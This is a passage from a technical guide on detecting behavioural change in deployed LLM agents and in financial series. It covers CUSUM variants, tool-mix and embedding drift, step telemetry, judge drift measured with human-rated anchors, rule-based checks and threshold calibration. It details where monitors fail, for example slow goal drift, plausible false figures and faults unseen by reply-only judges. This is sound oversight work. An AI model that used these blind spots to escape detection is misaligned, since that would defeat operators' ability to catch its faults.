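Suppose the operator of the refund agent uses the first 60 days as her training sample and sets a 5% cap. The daily number of failures has a standard deviation of 3.1. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3% on day 61, the expected sum reaches the boundary after about 15 days. If the rate rises on day 501 instead, that takes about 44 days. Page's CUSUM with the threshold of 5.7 takes about six days on average in both cases. The comparison favours Page's chart, because the operator supplies it with the baseline and the size of the change, while the econometric test has to estimate the baseline and watches for changes in both directions. The econometric test takes three times as long on day 501 as on day 61 because its boundary is by then more than three times as high. Its sum may also start far from zero, after 440 days of random variation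 without a reset.

The boundary has to rise because it caps the lifetime false-alarm probability over an unlimited number of days. The false-alarm risk per day must therefore shrink towards zero, and the monitor becomes less sensitive as it does. With Page's constant threshold, the risk per day and the detection delay stay about the same for as long as the chart runs, but the lifetime false-alarm probability is 1.

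For a monitor that runs for years and restarts after each alarm, that drawback is minor, and the average run length is the better guarantee. Restarting the econometric test also requires a new break-free training sample. An analyst could restart it once a year to keep it sensitive, with a 5% cap on the probability of a false alarm each time. She would then get a false alarm at most once every twenty years on average, so she would in effect be controlling the average run length.

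The cap limits the total risk of a false alarm, but the shape of the boundary determines when false alarms are likely to come. Anatolyev and Kosenok calculated boundaries that spread the risk evenly, so that a false alarm is as likely in the first half of the monitoring period as in the second. This is possible only if the period has a fixed end, because any constant risk per year would eventually exceed a 5% cap. An operator who plans to retire an agent after two years could use such a boundary to keep most of the 5% risk from falling in the first few months.

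### What returns do to the test

These calculations treat the errors as independent, so that a sum of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If each error tends to resemble the one before it, errors cancel out less and the sum wanders further. The variance it gains per observation is then the *long-run variance*,

$$\sigma^2_{LR} = \sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty} \operatorname{cov}(X_0, X_j),$$

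which adds to the ordinary variance all the covariances between observations at different times. Suppose neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary variance. In the table above, the boundary at ten times the training length is three standard deviations away, but for these data it is really only 1.75 away. A single look on that date would give a false alarm 8% of the time, and the investor had allowed 5% for the monitor's entire life.

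Daily returns have little correlation with one another, but their sizes do. Large moves, up or down, tend to follow large moves, a pattern known as *volatility clustering*. The standard model of it is GARCH, in which the variance of today's return depends on yesterday's return and yesterday's variance:

$$\sigma_t^2 = b_0 + b_1 r_{t-1}^2 + \gamma\,\sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

When $b_1 + \gamma$ is close to one, turbulence takes months to die down. A calm quarter followed by a turbulent one can then look like a structural break in risk, even though the same equation produced both.

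Returns also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. This is a particular problem for an investor who monitors squared returns to detect a change in risk, because one return of six standard deviations adds 36 times as much to her sum as an average squared return.

The usual remedy for dependence is to replace $\hat\sigma$ in the alarm rule with an estimate of the long-run standard deviation. Otto and Breitung show that the limiting distribution is then the same as for uncorrelated errors, but they warn that the estimate can distort false-alarm rates in samples of ordinary size. If the data used for the estimate contain the break, the break looks like strong dependence and inflates the estimate, so a larger break can be harder to detect. Casini and Perron describe simulations in which the power of one retrospective test falls towards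 zero as the shift in the mean grows. A monitor can avoid this problem by estimating the long-run variance from the training sample alone.

The standard boundaries do not work on the residuals from a GARCH model, which are returns divided by their predicted volatility to remove the clustering. *Monitoring for Disruptions in Financial Markets* (Andreou and Ghysels, 2004) explains that they fail because the running sum of the residuals does not behave like a Brownian motion, since its covariances depend on the model's parameters. Other researchers have built sequential tests for the GARCH parameters themselves, but estimating those takes a thousand or more daily observations, or about four years of trading.

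Andreou and Ghysels instead monitored the size of returns directly, using a long-run variance estimate. They measured the false-alarm rate, with a target of 10%, by simulating half-hourly returns from GARCH models with no break, 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives the rates for their more persistent model, on records ten times as long as the training sample. It compares the boundary of Chu and colleagues with a straight line proposed by Achim Zeileis and colleagues.

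| Daily measurement | Chu boundary, 75 training days | Chu boundary, 500 days | Straight line, 75 days | Straight line, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared return | 26.3% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 23.4% |
| Absolute return | 18.6% | 12.6% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| Sum of squared half-hourly returns | 25.6% | 18.1% | 31.6% | 18.9% |
| Sum of absolute half-hourly returns | 20.1% | 13.0% | 26.1% | 14.5% |

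Every false-alarm rate is above the target, and with 75 days of training some are about three times as high. Absolute returns do better than squared returns in every column because they give less weight to extreme values. In the less persistent model, absolute daily returns with 500 training days and the Chu boundary gave false alarms 10.3% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate. The theory guarantees the intended rate only in the limit as the training sample grows, as with the two monitoring methods studied in *Change-point monitoring in linear models* (Aue, Horvath and colleagues, 2006). For data like these, even two years of training may not be enough to get close to that limit.

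The delay also depends on how volatility is measured. When the constant $b_0$ tripled soon after the training period, tripling the average variance, the Chu monitor took about 50 days to detect the change from daily squared or absolute returns. It took 24 days with the sums of half-hourly returns, because they measure each day's volatility more accurately. It took 70 days with RiskMetrics, an industry-standard moving average of squared returns, because the average keeps mixing old data with new.

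Checking more often does not always speed up detection. With normally distributed shocks, monitoring squared returns twice a day instead of once cut the average delay from 51 days to 35. With heavy-tailed shocks, the same change roughly doubled the delay, from 52 days to 106.

### Breaks that come late

The widening boundary makes late breaks hard to detect in returns, too. In the simulations by Andreou and Ghysels, the Chu monitor for squared returns took about 50 days to detect a tripling of $b_0$ just after the training period, and 156 days to detect one at three times the training length. With the straight-line boundary, the delays were 56 and 119 days. The straight line is lower later on, so it detects late breaks faster, but it also gives more false alarms (see the table above), which accounts for some of its speed. Katsouris (2021), in *Sequential Break-Point Detection in Stationary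 Time Series*, also found in newer simulations that performance depends on the size and timing of the break.

Otto and Breitung trace the weakness to the order of summation. Before a break, the forecast errors average zero, so they add only noise to the sum. Their *backward CUSUM* starts with the latest error and works back in time, so it adds the informative errors first. They tested it retrospectively on simulated samples of 200 observations at the 5% level. When the break came 90% of the way through, the backward test detected it in 56.4% of samples and the ordinary forward test in 5.8%, barely above the forward test's false-alarm rate of 4.2%. The forward test does better on early breaks, detecting one 10% of the way through in 73.6% of samples, compared with 54.4% for the backward test.

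A new observation gives the backward sum a new starting point, so rerunning the test every day would bring back the problem of repeated testing. Otto and Breitung therefore proposed a *stacked* version for monitoring. On each day $t$ it considers the sums back to every earlier day $s$ since monitoring began, and raises an alarm if any of them satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t} w_i\right| > \lambda\left(1 + \frac{2(t-s+1)}{m}\right).$$

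The boundary now depends on the number of days in the sum rather than the age of the monitor. For a stream with a constant mean, a 5% cap and a record ten times as long as the training sample, $\lambda$ is 1.46. With the refund agent's 60 training days, the expected sum crosses the boundary about ten days after a rise on day 61 and about nine days after a rise on day 501. In the original test, these delays are 15 and 44 days.

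Page's CUSUM also uses the largest sum over all possible starting dates, so it still detects changes quickly late in a deployment. The stacked test adds a cap on the false-alarm probability for the whole monitoring period, but the operator has to fix the end of that period in advance and recompute a growing number of sums every day. A version without an end date exists, but its boundary must again rise with time.

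The basic test on forecast errors can also miss a change in a fund's sensitivity to a market factor. If the factor averages zero, the forecast errors still average zero after the change, so their sum does not drift. Otto and Breitung correct this by also weighting each error by the explanatory variables.

Groen and colleagues, writing for the Bank of England, consider tests on a single series "inherently conservative" because the cap on false alarms leaves little power to detect real breaks. They tried to regain power by monitoring many series at once. Their monitor computes a sum for each series, removes the correlation between series, and tracks the largest sum, which requires a higher boundary. With 80 independent series and a 5% cap overall, each series may have a lifetime false-alarm probability of only 0.064%. In the alarm rule above, that raises the constant from 5.99 to 14.7, and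 the boundary at the start of monitoring from 2.4 to 3.8.

Groen and colleagues applied the method to UK retail price inflation after 2001, a period when house and energy prices swung widely. Tests on the overall index found no break, while the combined test on its components signalled one in 2005. Looking back over the full data, they concluded that the index may have had a break, but called the evidence "not overwhelming".

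### Forty months instead of forty years

Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) applied Page's version of CUSUM to fund managers, so their guarantee is an average run length. The 40-month delay is hard to interpret without that figure. Uthaisaad (2022) reports it in *cusumActMgr*, the documentation for a program that implements the method. With the threshold used there, the chart gives a false alarm every 84 months on average and takes 41 months to detect the loss of skill.

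Each month, the program calculates the fund's excess return, which is its logarithmic return minus the benchmark's, and divides it by a running estimate of its standard deviation. The manager's *information ratio* is the yearly average of the excess return divided by its yearly standard deviation. The chart is designed to detect a fall in this ratio from 0.5, which is very good, to zero. A ratio of 0.5 equals a monthly average of $0.5/\sqrt{12} = 0.144$ standard deviations, so the allowance is half that, 0.072. The program raises an alarm when the cumulative sum passes 6.66, then resets the sum.

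To handle volatility clustering and heavy tails, the program also caps extreme values at four standard deviations and updates its volatility estimate faster when new returns look inconsistent with the current one.

Siegmund's formula gives almost the same figures. For a shift of 0.144 standard deviations, a threshold of about 6.4 gives an average run length of 84 months between false alarms and an average detection delay of 41 months. If the manager's information ratio falls further, to −0.5, the average delay drops to about 25 months.

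False alarms are frequent relative to the detection delay. A manager whose skill has not changed has roughly a one in three chance of triggering an alarm within the first 41 months. This is acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look, as the three researchers intended, but an investor who fired managers whenever an alarm occurred would lose many good ones.

Comparing 40 years with 40 months also exaggerates CUSUM's gain in speed, because the two figures assume different information ratios. The 40-year figure fits a ratio of 0.3, while the chart uses 0.5. Uthaisaad notes that at 0.5 an ordinary t-test takes 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. At the same ratio, then, CUSUM is between four and five times as fast, not twelve times, and some of that advantage comes from tolerating a false alarm every seven years.

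According to Uthaisaad, an information ratio of 0.5 over five years or more is exceptional, and most active managers have ratios close to zero. A typical manager is therefore below the chart's baseline from the start and sets off an alarm after about 41 months, even if performance hasn't changed. The alarm suggests that the manager isn't outperforming now, but it can't show that the manager ever did. Morgan Stanley Investment Management has added comparisons with similar funds and tests of stock-picking ability to the method, but says that no independent third party has evaluated its approach.

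An investor who finds one false alarm every seven years too many can raise the threshold, but this adds far more delay than in the factory-style examples, where a more than fiftyfold increase in the average run length added eight observations to the delay. By Siegmund's formula, extending the time between false alarms from seven years to twenty nearly doubles the delay, from 41 months to 80. A shift of 0.144 standard deviations adds so little evidence each month that, at these thresholds, the sum for a manager who has lost all skill still looks much like a good manager's.

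## How to choose what to measure on an agent

An operator has to decide how to turn the text, tool calls and tool replies in an agent's log into numbers that a detector can use. This decision can affect the detection delay more than the choice of detector, because a poor measurement discards most of the evidence before the detector receives it.

Xie lists several candidate scores, including the rate of human corrections and error rates for subgroups. Subgroups matter for the refund agent because its new model version fails more often on only one kind of request. Suppose that kind makes up a tenth of the 500 daily calls. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, but the rate among those 50 calls rises from 2% to 12%. Those 50 calls provide 6.0 units of evidence a day, compared with 1.1 from the pooled count. The operator doesn't know in advance which kind will break, so she needs ten charts,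 one for each kind of request, and a higher threshold for each. Raising the threshold from log 300 = 5.7 to log 3,000 = 8.0 is enough to keep false alarms as rare as before. The alarm then usually comes by the second day instead of after six.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) found the same effect in scores from a language-model judge. When quality fell slightly on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whatever the judging budget. A monitor with a separate statistic for each topic and scoring criterion detected it at the same budgets.

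The main candidates differ in what they respond to, what they cost and how soon they deliver a value:

| Measurement | Responds to | Tends to miss | Cost | Value arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use frequencies | A new model or a new way of working | Wrong content in the usual calls | Almost nothing, since the log already holds the calls | At the end of an episode |
| Embeddings | Changes in wording, topic or stated reasoning | Small errors, such as a wrong amount | One embedding per text, plus extra runs if the inputs are fixed | After each reply or scheduled test |
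| Step telemetry | Loops, tool errors, sudden changes of behaviour | Plausible but false data | Under a millisecond per step | During the episode |
| Judge scores | Qualities for which nobody can write a rule | Anything outside the judge's input | One model call per item | Shortly after the reply |
| Checkable outcomes | Violations of rules written beforehand | Anything without a rule | Programming time | Between the same step and weeks later |

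### Tool counts and the mix of actions

Tool-use frequencies can reveal a new model even when the agent succeeds as often as before. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared pairs of models on tasks that both had solved, at least 55 tasks per pair. The comparison used the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie from their average $M$:

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

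Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With base-two logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root are both 0 for identical mixes of tools and 1 for mixes with no tool in common. Models from the same company had similar mixes, while GPT and Claude models used different mixes when solving the same tasks. These comparisons were between known models, but if a supplier silently swapped one for another, the logged tool mix would show the same difference.

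Some counts are far more informative than others. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analysed 7,040 tasks by 20 models in environments that change over time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both made between 13 and 14 calls per task to their current environment, but GPT-5.4 looked up its earlier records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 6.41 times. An operator who charted only calls to the environment would probably miss an upgrade from one to the other, while a chart of record lookups would show it almost at once.

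Counts can also change when nothing is wrong with the agent. In the same tasks, the average number of tool rounds (turns with at least one call) rose from 10.7 to 12.7 when the environment changed, then fell back to 11.2 by the fourth affected task. A CUSUM designed for lasting shifts may miss such a short rise, or raise an alarm only after the agent has adapted.

Ordinary variation between runs limits what a chart can detect. *AgentMark* (2026) had agents repeat the same tasks in three independent runs and compared their action probabilities. The divergence between runs was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. Averaged over all steps, it was 0.18 on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and 0.46 on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, because runs that differ early go on to differ more. A chart of first actions is therefore less noisy, but it misses any change that appears later in an episode.

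A change in the mix of actions may also come before anything forbidden happens. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, tested this idea for regulated finance in a simulation at the bank Santander's AI laboratory. The agents were decision rules, not language models, and chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. At each step, a distributional monitor compared 400 decisions with the expected mix, using $1 - D_{JS}/\log 2$, while another monitor counted prohibited actions. Both thresholds allowed false alarms in at most 5% of clean episodes. The distributional monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions exceeded 10% of decisions, compared with 12 steps for the count.

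The researchers designed the drift to reshuffle only the permitted actions for 70 steps, then raise the prohibited share towards 35%. The count could not react during those 70 steps, so most of the distributional monitor's 53-step advantage follows from the design. The monitor would not have this advantage if a real drift began with prohibited actions, and its early alarm would be false if a reshuffle led to nothing worse. The researchers do not claim that it is generally superior, and they name multivariate CUSUM tests among the simpler methods that a field trial should compare.

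In another of the team's simulations, 200 credit-scoring components assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had sparser records. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, even though every component passed its own equal-treatment check throughout. To detect the problem, a bank has to compute the approval gap across all components together, because a chart of the individual check results would show only passes.

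### Embeddings and direct tests of the model

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In simulations, Helm and colleagues asked every agent the same 50 questions at each point in time, averaged the embeddings of the answers to each question, and measured the distances between these averages. Since the questions never change, a new group of customers cannot affect the measurement. However, the operator has to pay for the extra runs and learns little about requests that differ from the test questions. The published version also fits one map to all dates at once, so a day's position depends partly on later data. For live monitoring, the operator would have to fix the map beforehand.

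Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose embedding the agent's written reasoning. They imagine an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons. The approval rate stays flat, while the reasoning changes in a way that an attacker might exploit. They average the embeddings of validated runs into a baseline vector $g$, average the latest 100 production runs into a vector $p$, and measure

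$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\|g\|\,\|p\|}.$$

The baseline needs at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents and 50 for the least risky. It is no longer valid once the supplier updates the agent's model or the operator updates the embedding model. A large $D$ is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a fault, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

Such distances are never exactly zero, because both averages contain sampling noise. With 500 baseline runs and 100 recent ones, the noise in $D$ is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut is to set the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, but the noise in that comparison is proportional to only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. With that threshold, about 90% of the riskiest agents exceeded a limit that only 5% should have exceeded, although nothing about them had changed. Narayanan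 and Nagaraj removed the problem by drawing samples of 500 and 100 when setting the threshold. Their tests used artificial vectors, so we don't yet know how well the measure separates real reasoning.

An operator can combine many features into one measurement. *AgentAssay* (2026) condenses the record of each run into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 20 to 40 numbers, then uses Hotelling's $T^2$, a t-test for several numbers at once, to compare two batches of runs. In preliminary experiments the fingerprints varied in only three to eight independent directions, which reduces the number of runs the test needs. The test is retrospective, so if an operator repeated it every morning, each repeat would add another chance of a false alarm.

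If the operator mainly fears a silent model update, she can test the model directly instead of the agent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities the supplier reports for a one-token reply. The method detected changes as small as a single step of further training, at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods, but only some suppliers report these probabilities. The price per test matters because the operator has to keep repeating it, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out. A daily test could have flagged the refund agent's new model on day 61, but it would also flag every harmless update and miss any fault in the payment service.

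### Predicting the next step

Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is an unusually thorough test of step telemetry, the data that each step leaves in the log. It covers 2,823 episodes in 25 data sets, with agents running on three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected most of the failures at a known step, which makes the delay before an alarm measurable.

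The monitor records 43 numbers per step in three channels: an embedding of the text, the model's uncertainty about its choice of words, and action data such as the tool called, the time taken and any error. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Each channel has its own CUSUM on the squared prediction error, scaled by its usual size in healthy runs, and the alarm depends on the largest of the three sums. Averaging would have diluted a change that appeared only in the four uncertainty numbers. In simulated data, keeping separate sums mattered more than the choice of network, since another type of network did better than Dubey's once it had them too.

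Dubey set the threshold at a level that the sum exceeds at some point in 5% of healthy validation episodes. That 5% is a false-alarm probability per episode, so an operator whose agent completes 100 episodes a day should expect about five false alarms a day, even if the calibration is perfect.

Detection varied widely by type of failure, and between data sets for the same type:

| Failure | Share of failures detected |
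|---|---|
| Looping (the agent repeats itself) | 48% to 100% |
| Tool cascade (one tool error follows another) | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine data sets |
| Goal drift (the agent abruptly leaves its task) | 66% to 86% in four of five data sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The last two failures corrupt the agent's information without changing its behaviour much. Dubey added nine numbers that describe the content of tool results, for instance whether a result fits the query. Detection then rose from 27% to 58% for content failures and from 74% to 79% for behavioural failures. The detector still missed wrong but plausible figures, because nothing in the log shows that they are wrong. It also missed slow goal drift. CUSUM is good at adding up small shifts, but when an agent changes gradually, each step remains predictable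 from the last, so there is little prediction error to add up.

The monitor also needs several steps after a failure to detect it reliably. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that scores each step on its own by its distance from healthy steps. In 1,002 episodes with injected failures, the CUSUM-based monitor detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when at most three steps followed, 14 points more with four to eight steps, and 40 points more with nine or more. Detection also improved with more steps in AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. There the monitor caught 51% of failures followed by at least nine steps and none of those followed by three or fewer. But 61% of failures in that collection were followed by three steps or fewer, and only 7% by at least nine. Overall the monitor detected 4.8% of them, about as many as an operator would catch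 by flagging one episode in twenty at random.

But its AUROC on the same collection was 0.745. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the scores rank episodes, regardless of the threshold, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless at the threshold its operator has chosen.

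The baseline was specific to one model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools, AUROC fell to 0.527 and 75% of healthy episodes set off an alarm. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised AUROC to 0.885, so the telemetry was still informative and the old baseline was at fault. For the refund agent, the supplier's update might itself set off alarms on most healthy episodes. The operator would learn that something had changed but would have no working failure monitor until she had collected new healthy runs.

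A change of settings can be almost as disruptive. The *sampling temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0.9, the monitor gave false alarms on 36% of healthy episodes, even when its baseline came from runs at the same temperature. Thirty episodes at this temperature produced 11 failures, although no faults were injected. Seven were silent stops, which telemetry missed. A five-line program that looks for an empty final step caught all seven. Three were invented counts, and the monitor caught one of them.

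### Judges with blind spots and judges that change

A judge can assess whether an explanation is clear or a refusal polite, but it can assess only what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds, using 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one injected fault each. Four of the six fault types left the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, a refund issued without the required eligibility check produces the same message as a proper one. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often.

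When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, but it was less reliable at checking replies. Mohammadi added four invented promises to replies, and the model flagged one of them every time but the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

A judge's value for change detection depends on how much more often it flags faulty runs than correct ones. Across all fault types, the difference was 16 percentage points for the reply-only judge, which flagged 33% of correct runs, and 83 points for the step-by-step judge. If the share of faulty runs rises from 5% to 15% with the same mix of faults, the reply-only judge's flag rate rises from 33.8% to 35.4%, and the step-by-step judge's from 4.1% to 12.4%. Each run scored by the step-by-step judge then provides about a hundred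 times as much evidence of the change as one scored by the reply-only judge, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Judges and telemetry tend to miss different failures. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy episodes. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted-content cases. The telemetry monitor caught every corrupted-content case in the same data. A cheap monitor can also trigger calls to the judge. In simulations with the judge's measured error rates, this took 6% of the calls needed to judge every step and kept 43% of the detections.

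A judge is a model that its supplier can update. If the refund agent's average score falls, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter, and the scores alone do not show which. Yitao Li separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 items that people have already rated. After every fifth item in the live stream, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The agent cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

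Two monitors run in parallel, and both accumulate evidence as winnings from bets. The main monitor looks for a fall in the live scores, using a cheap judge on every item and a strong judge on a 30% sample. The anchor monitor looks for a change in the gap, in either direction. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the agent. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. It does so even if the agent has changed too, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The operator must then correct the judge before she can tell whether the agent has also become worse.

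Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 items with a change after 300, running each case 60 times. In one case, a later Gemini model replaced the judge and raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchor monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries, after roughly 500 items. With only 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each set. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it also lowered the live scores. On the assistant answers, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 91 of 120 runs when it waited 50 items for the anchor alarm and in 110 when it waited 300.

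Conventional detectors did badly on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. Li also tried a Page-Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM that alarms when a running sum rises far enough above its lowest point, and calibrated its threshold on 60 drift-free streams. It gave false alarms on 8% of streams and detected the more lenient judge on only 8%, which is no better than chance. It detected the change on 40% of the summary streams. The betting-based monitor gave false alarms on 3% of streams and detected the lenient judge on nearly all the streams of assistant answers. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since any CUSUM performs poorly when its allowance is too large for the shift, and Page-Hinkley did detect a larger artificial shift every time.

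At the prices Li used, a strong judge costs about $1,560 per million items, and a cheap judge costs an eighth as much. Compared with using the strong judge on every item, the full arrangement costs 64% as much. A version that costs 21% as much as the strong judge alone missed most real drops in quality.

Anchors cannot show how the judge treats outputs unlike them. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared the verdicts of unchanged judges with actual test results for 35 coding agents. The judges accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent. Adjusting the verdicts with error rates from the agent's previous version raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A higher average score after an upgrade may therefore partly mean that the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. To find out, the operator needs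 people or automatic tests to check a sample of the new version's work.

### Outcomes that a program can check

Some results can be checked without a judge. Dubey wrote three short checks for the agents' tasks, none of which needs a baseline or a threshold. They recompute the total in the answer from the tool results the agent received, confirm that the agent made every required call, and test whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return.

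On the same episodes, the checks caught 60% of failures, or 96% with the required-call check included, and flagged none of the 63 correct episodes. The CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 correct episodes (17%). With only 63 correct episodes, the checks' true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%, and Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these same episodes. But on 120 new episodes, the unchanged checks still caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the required-call check, and flagged none of the 64 correct episodes. Applied to Llama 3.1 without adjustment, they caught all 110 failures.

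Checks and CUSUM can be used together. A check finds the error in one episode, and a CUSUM on the daily number of failed checks shows whether errors have become more common. The refund agent's failed calls can be tracked this way. If the share of failed episodes rises from 5% to 15%, the 60% checks provide about ten times as much evidence per episode as the telemetry alarms, mainly because correct episodes add no noise. Where a task has a checkable result, an operator should start with checks and keep telemetry and judges for what no rule covers.

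Rules catch only the types of fault they cover. Mohammadi's eight rules for the support desk caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. An additional rule on the order of tool calls caught all 50 faults of one of the types they had missed, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent episodes that the original rules had passed. In those episodes, the agent had often reached an acceptable result by calling tools in a different order.

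Operators can also create checkable outcomes by running fixed tests. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that repeats its whole test suite every day, so a change in the model shows up within 24 hours. It treats any failure of a previously passed test as drift, which can cause false alarms when a model does not always give the same answer. If each of 200 tests fails by chance once in a thousand runs, there will be a false alarm on about 18% of days. *RADE* (2026) proposes recording the share of fixed requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from answering to refusing. That measure is easy to compute and interpret, but it would not change if the refund agent approved the same refunds for the wrong amounts.

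A check can take anywhere from one step to several weeks to give its result. Dubey's check on the form of tool results flagged 218 corrupted episodes, 215 of them within one step of the fault. A check that recomputes a total has to wait until the agent has given its answer, and a customer may not complain about a wrong refund until the next bank statement arrives.

Early results are valuable because the agent can still correct itself. Dubey reran 55 failed episodes, each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. The checks, not the CUSUM, triggered these repairs. A plain rerun recovered 16% of the failures, and telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. Telling it the correct value as well recovered only 36%, which is not clearly better than a plain rerun after allowing for the five methods tested. Across all 120 episodes, success rose from 52% to 73%, with about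 one extra model call per run. The repairs spoiled no correct answers because the checks had flagged none. If the CUSUM had been the trigger, about one in six correct episodes would have been rerun needlessly.

In a smaller trial of 25 live episodes, telemetry alarms did trigger the repairs. Retrying fixed goal drift in four of five cases, but it fixed no other kind of failure. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result, and the best response to the alarm was to stop the episode. Stopping this way halted looping agents after 10 steps instead of 30.

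## How to set a threshold from a limited record of normal behaviour

After choosing a measurement, an operator has to decide how much evidence should set off an alarm. Siegmund's formula gives a threshold when she knows the stream's baseline. In practice she has only a few dozen or a few hundred normal runs to estimate it from, because runs of an earlier model are a poor guide to the current one.

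So short a record proves little. Suppose she tests a monitor on $n$ normal runs and it never alarms. If its true false-alarm probability is $p$ per run, the chance of such a silent test is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Normal runs without an alarm | 95% upper limit on the false-alarm probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
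| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, applies this limit to monitors of long dialogues. A monitor that raises no alarm in two normal runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 75%. It takes 59 normal runs without an alarm to bring the limit below 5%.

The same limit holds if she sets the threshold at the highest value the detector reached in any of the $n$ runs, but not if she tries several detectors on the same runs and keeps the one that stayed silent.

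A longer record allows a lower threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for stopping agent runs that are likely to fail. The method records the detector's highest value in each successful run, sorts these maxima, and uses a binomial calculation to choose one as the threshold. It needs at least 59 successful runs to set a finite threshold with 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest maximum, and with 300 it is the ninth highest. Eight of the 300 recorded runs, or 2.7%, would then have set off an alarm. This is below 5% to allow for chance variation in the recorded runs. In tests on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, the method worked well with a few hundred recorded runs.

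The sample size is the number of runs, however many steps each one has, so thirty runs of 50 steps count as 30 observations, not 1,500. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats a complete run as one observation because a bad document early in a run can cause a bad tool call and then a bad answer. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

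Their rule limits the probability that the system accepts a run that later turns out to be faulty. At a 5% limit it needs as few as 19 runs, compared with the 59 runs above, because the limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. The 40 extra runs give the operator 95% confidence that a 5% limit holds for the set she collected.

### What pooling reveals and what it hides

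A short record also limits which changes a monitor can detect. Şenol derives the smallest detectable drop for a monitor that averages right and wrong answers over a window of $W$ turns in each of $m$ parallel dialogues. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the drop $\delta = p_0 - p_1$ must satisfy

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

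Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability of a single look and $\beta$ is the probability of detection. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 80\%$, the two $z$ values are 1.64 and 0.84. The table gives the smallest detectable drop from an accuracy of 0.80 with a window of 20 turns. The last column comes from simulations of complete detectors, which had 33 turns to find the drop.

| Dialogues pooled | One look | 67 looks, 5% in total | Simulated detectors |
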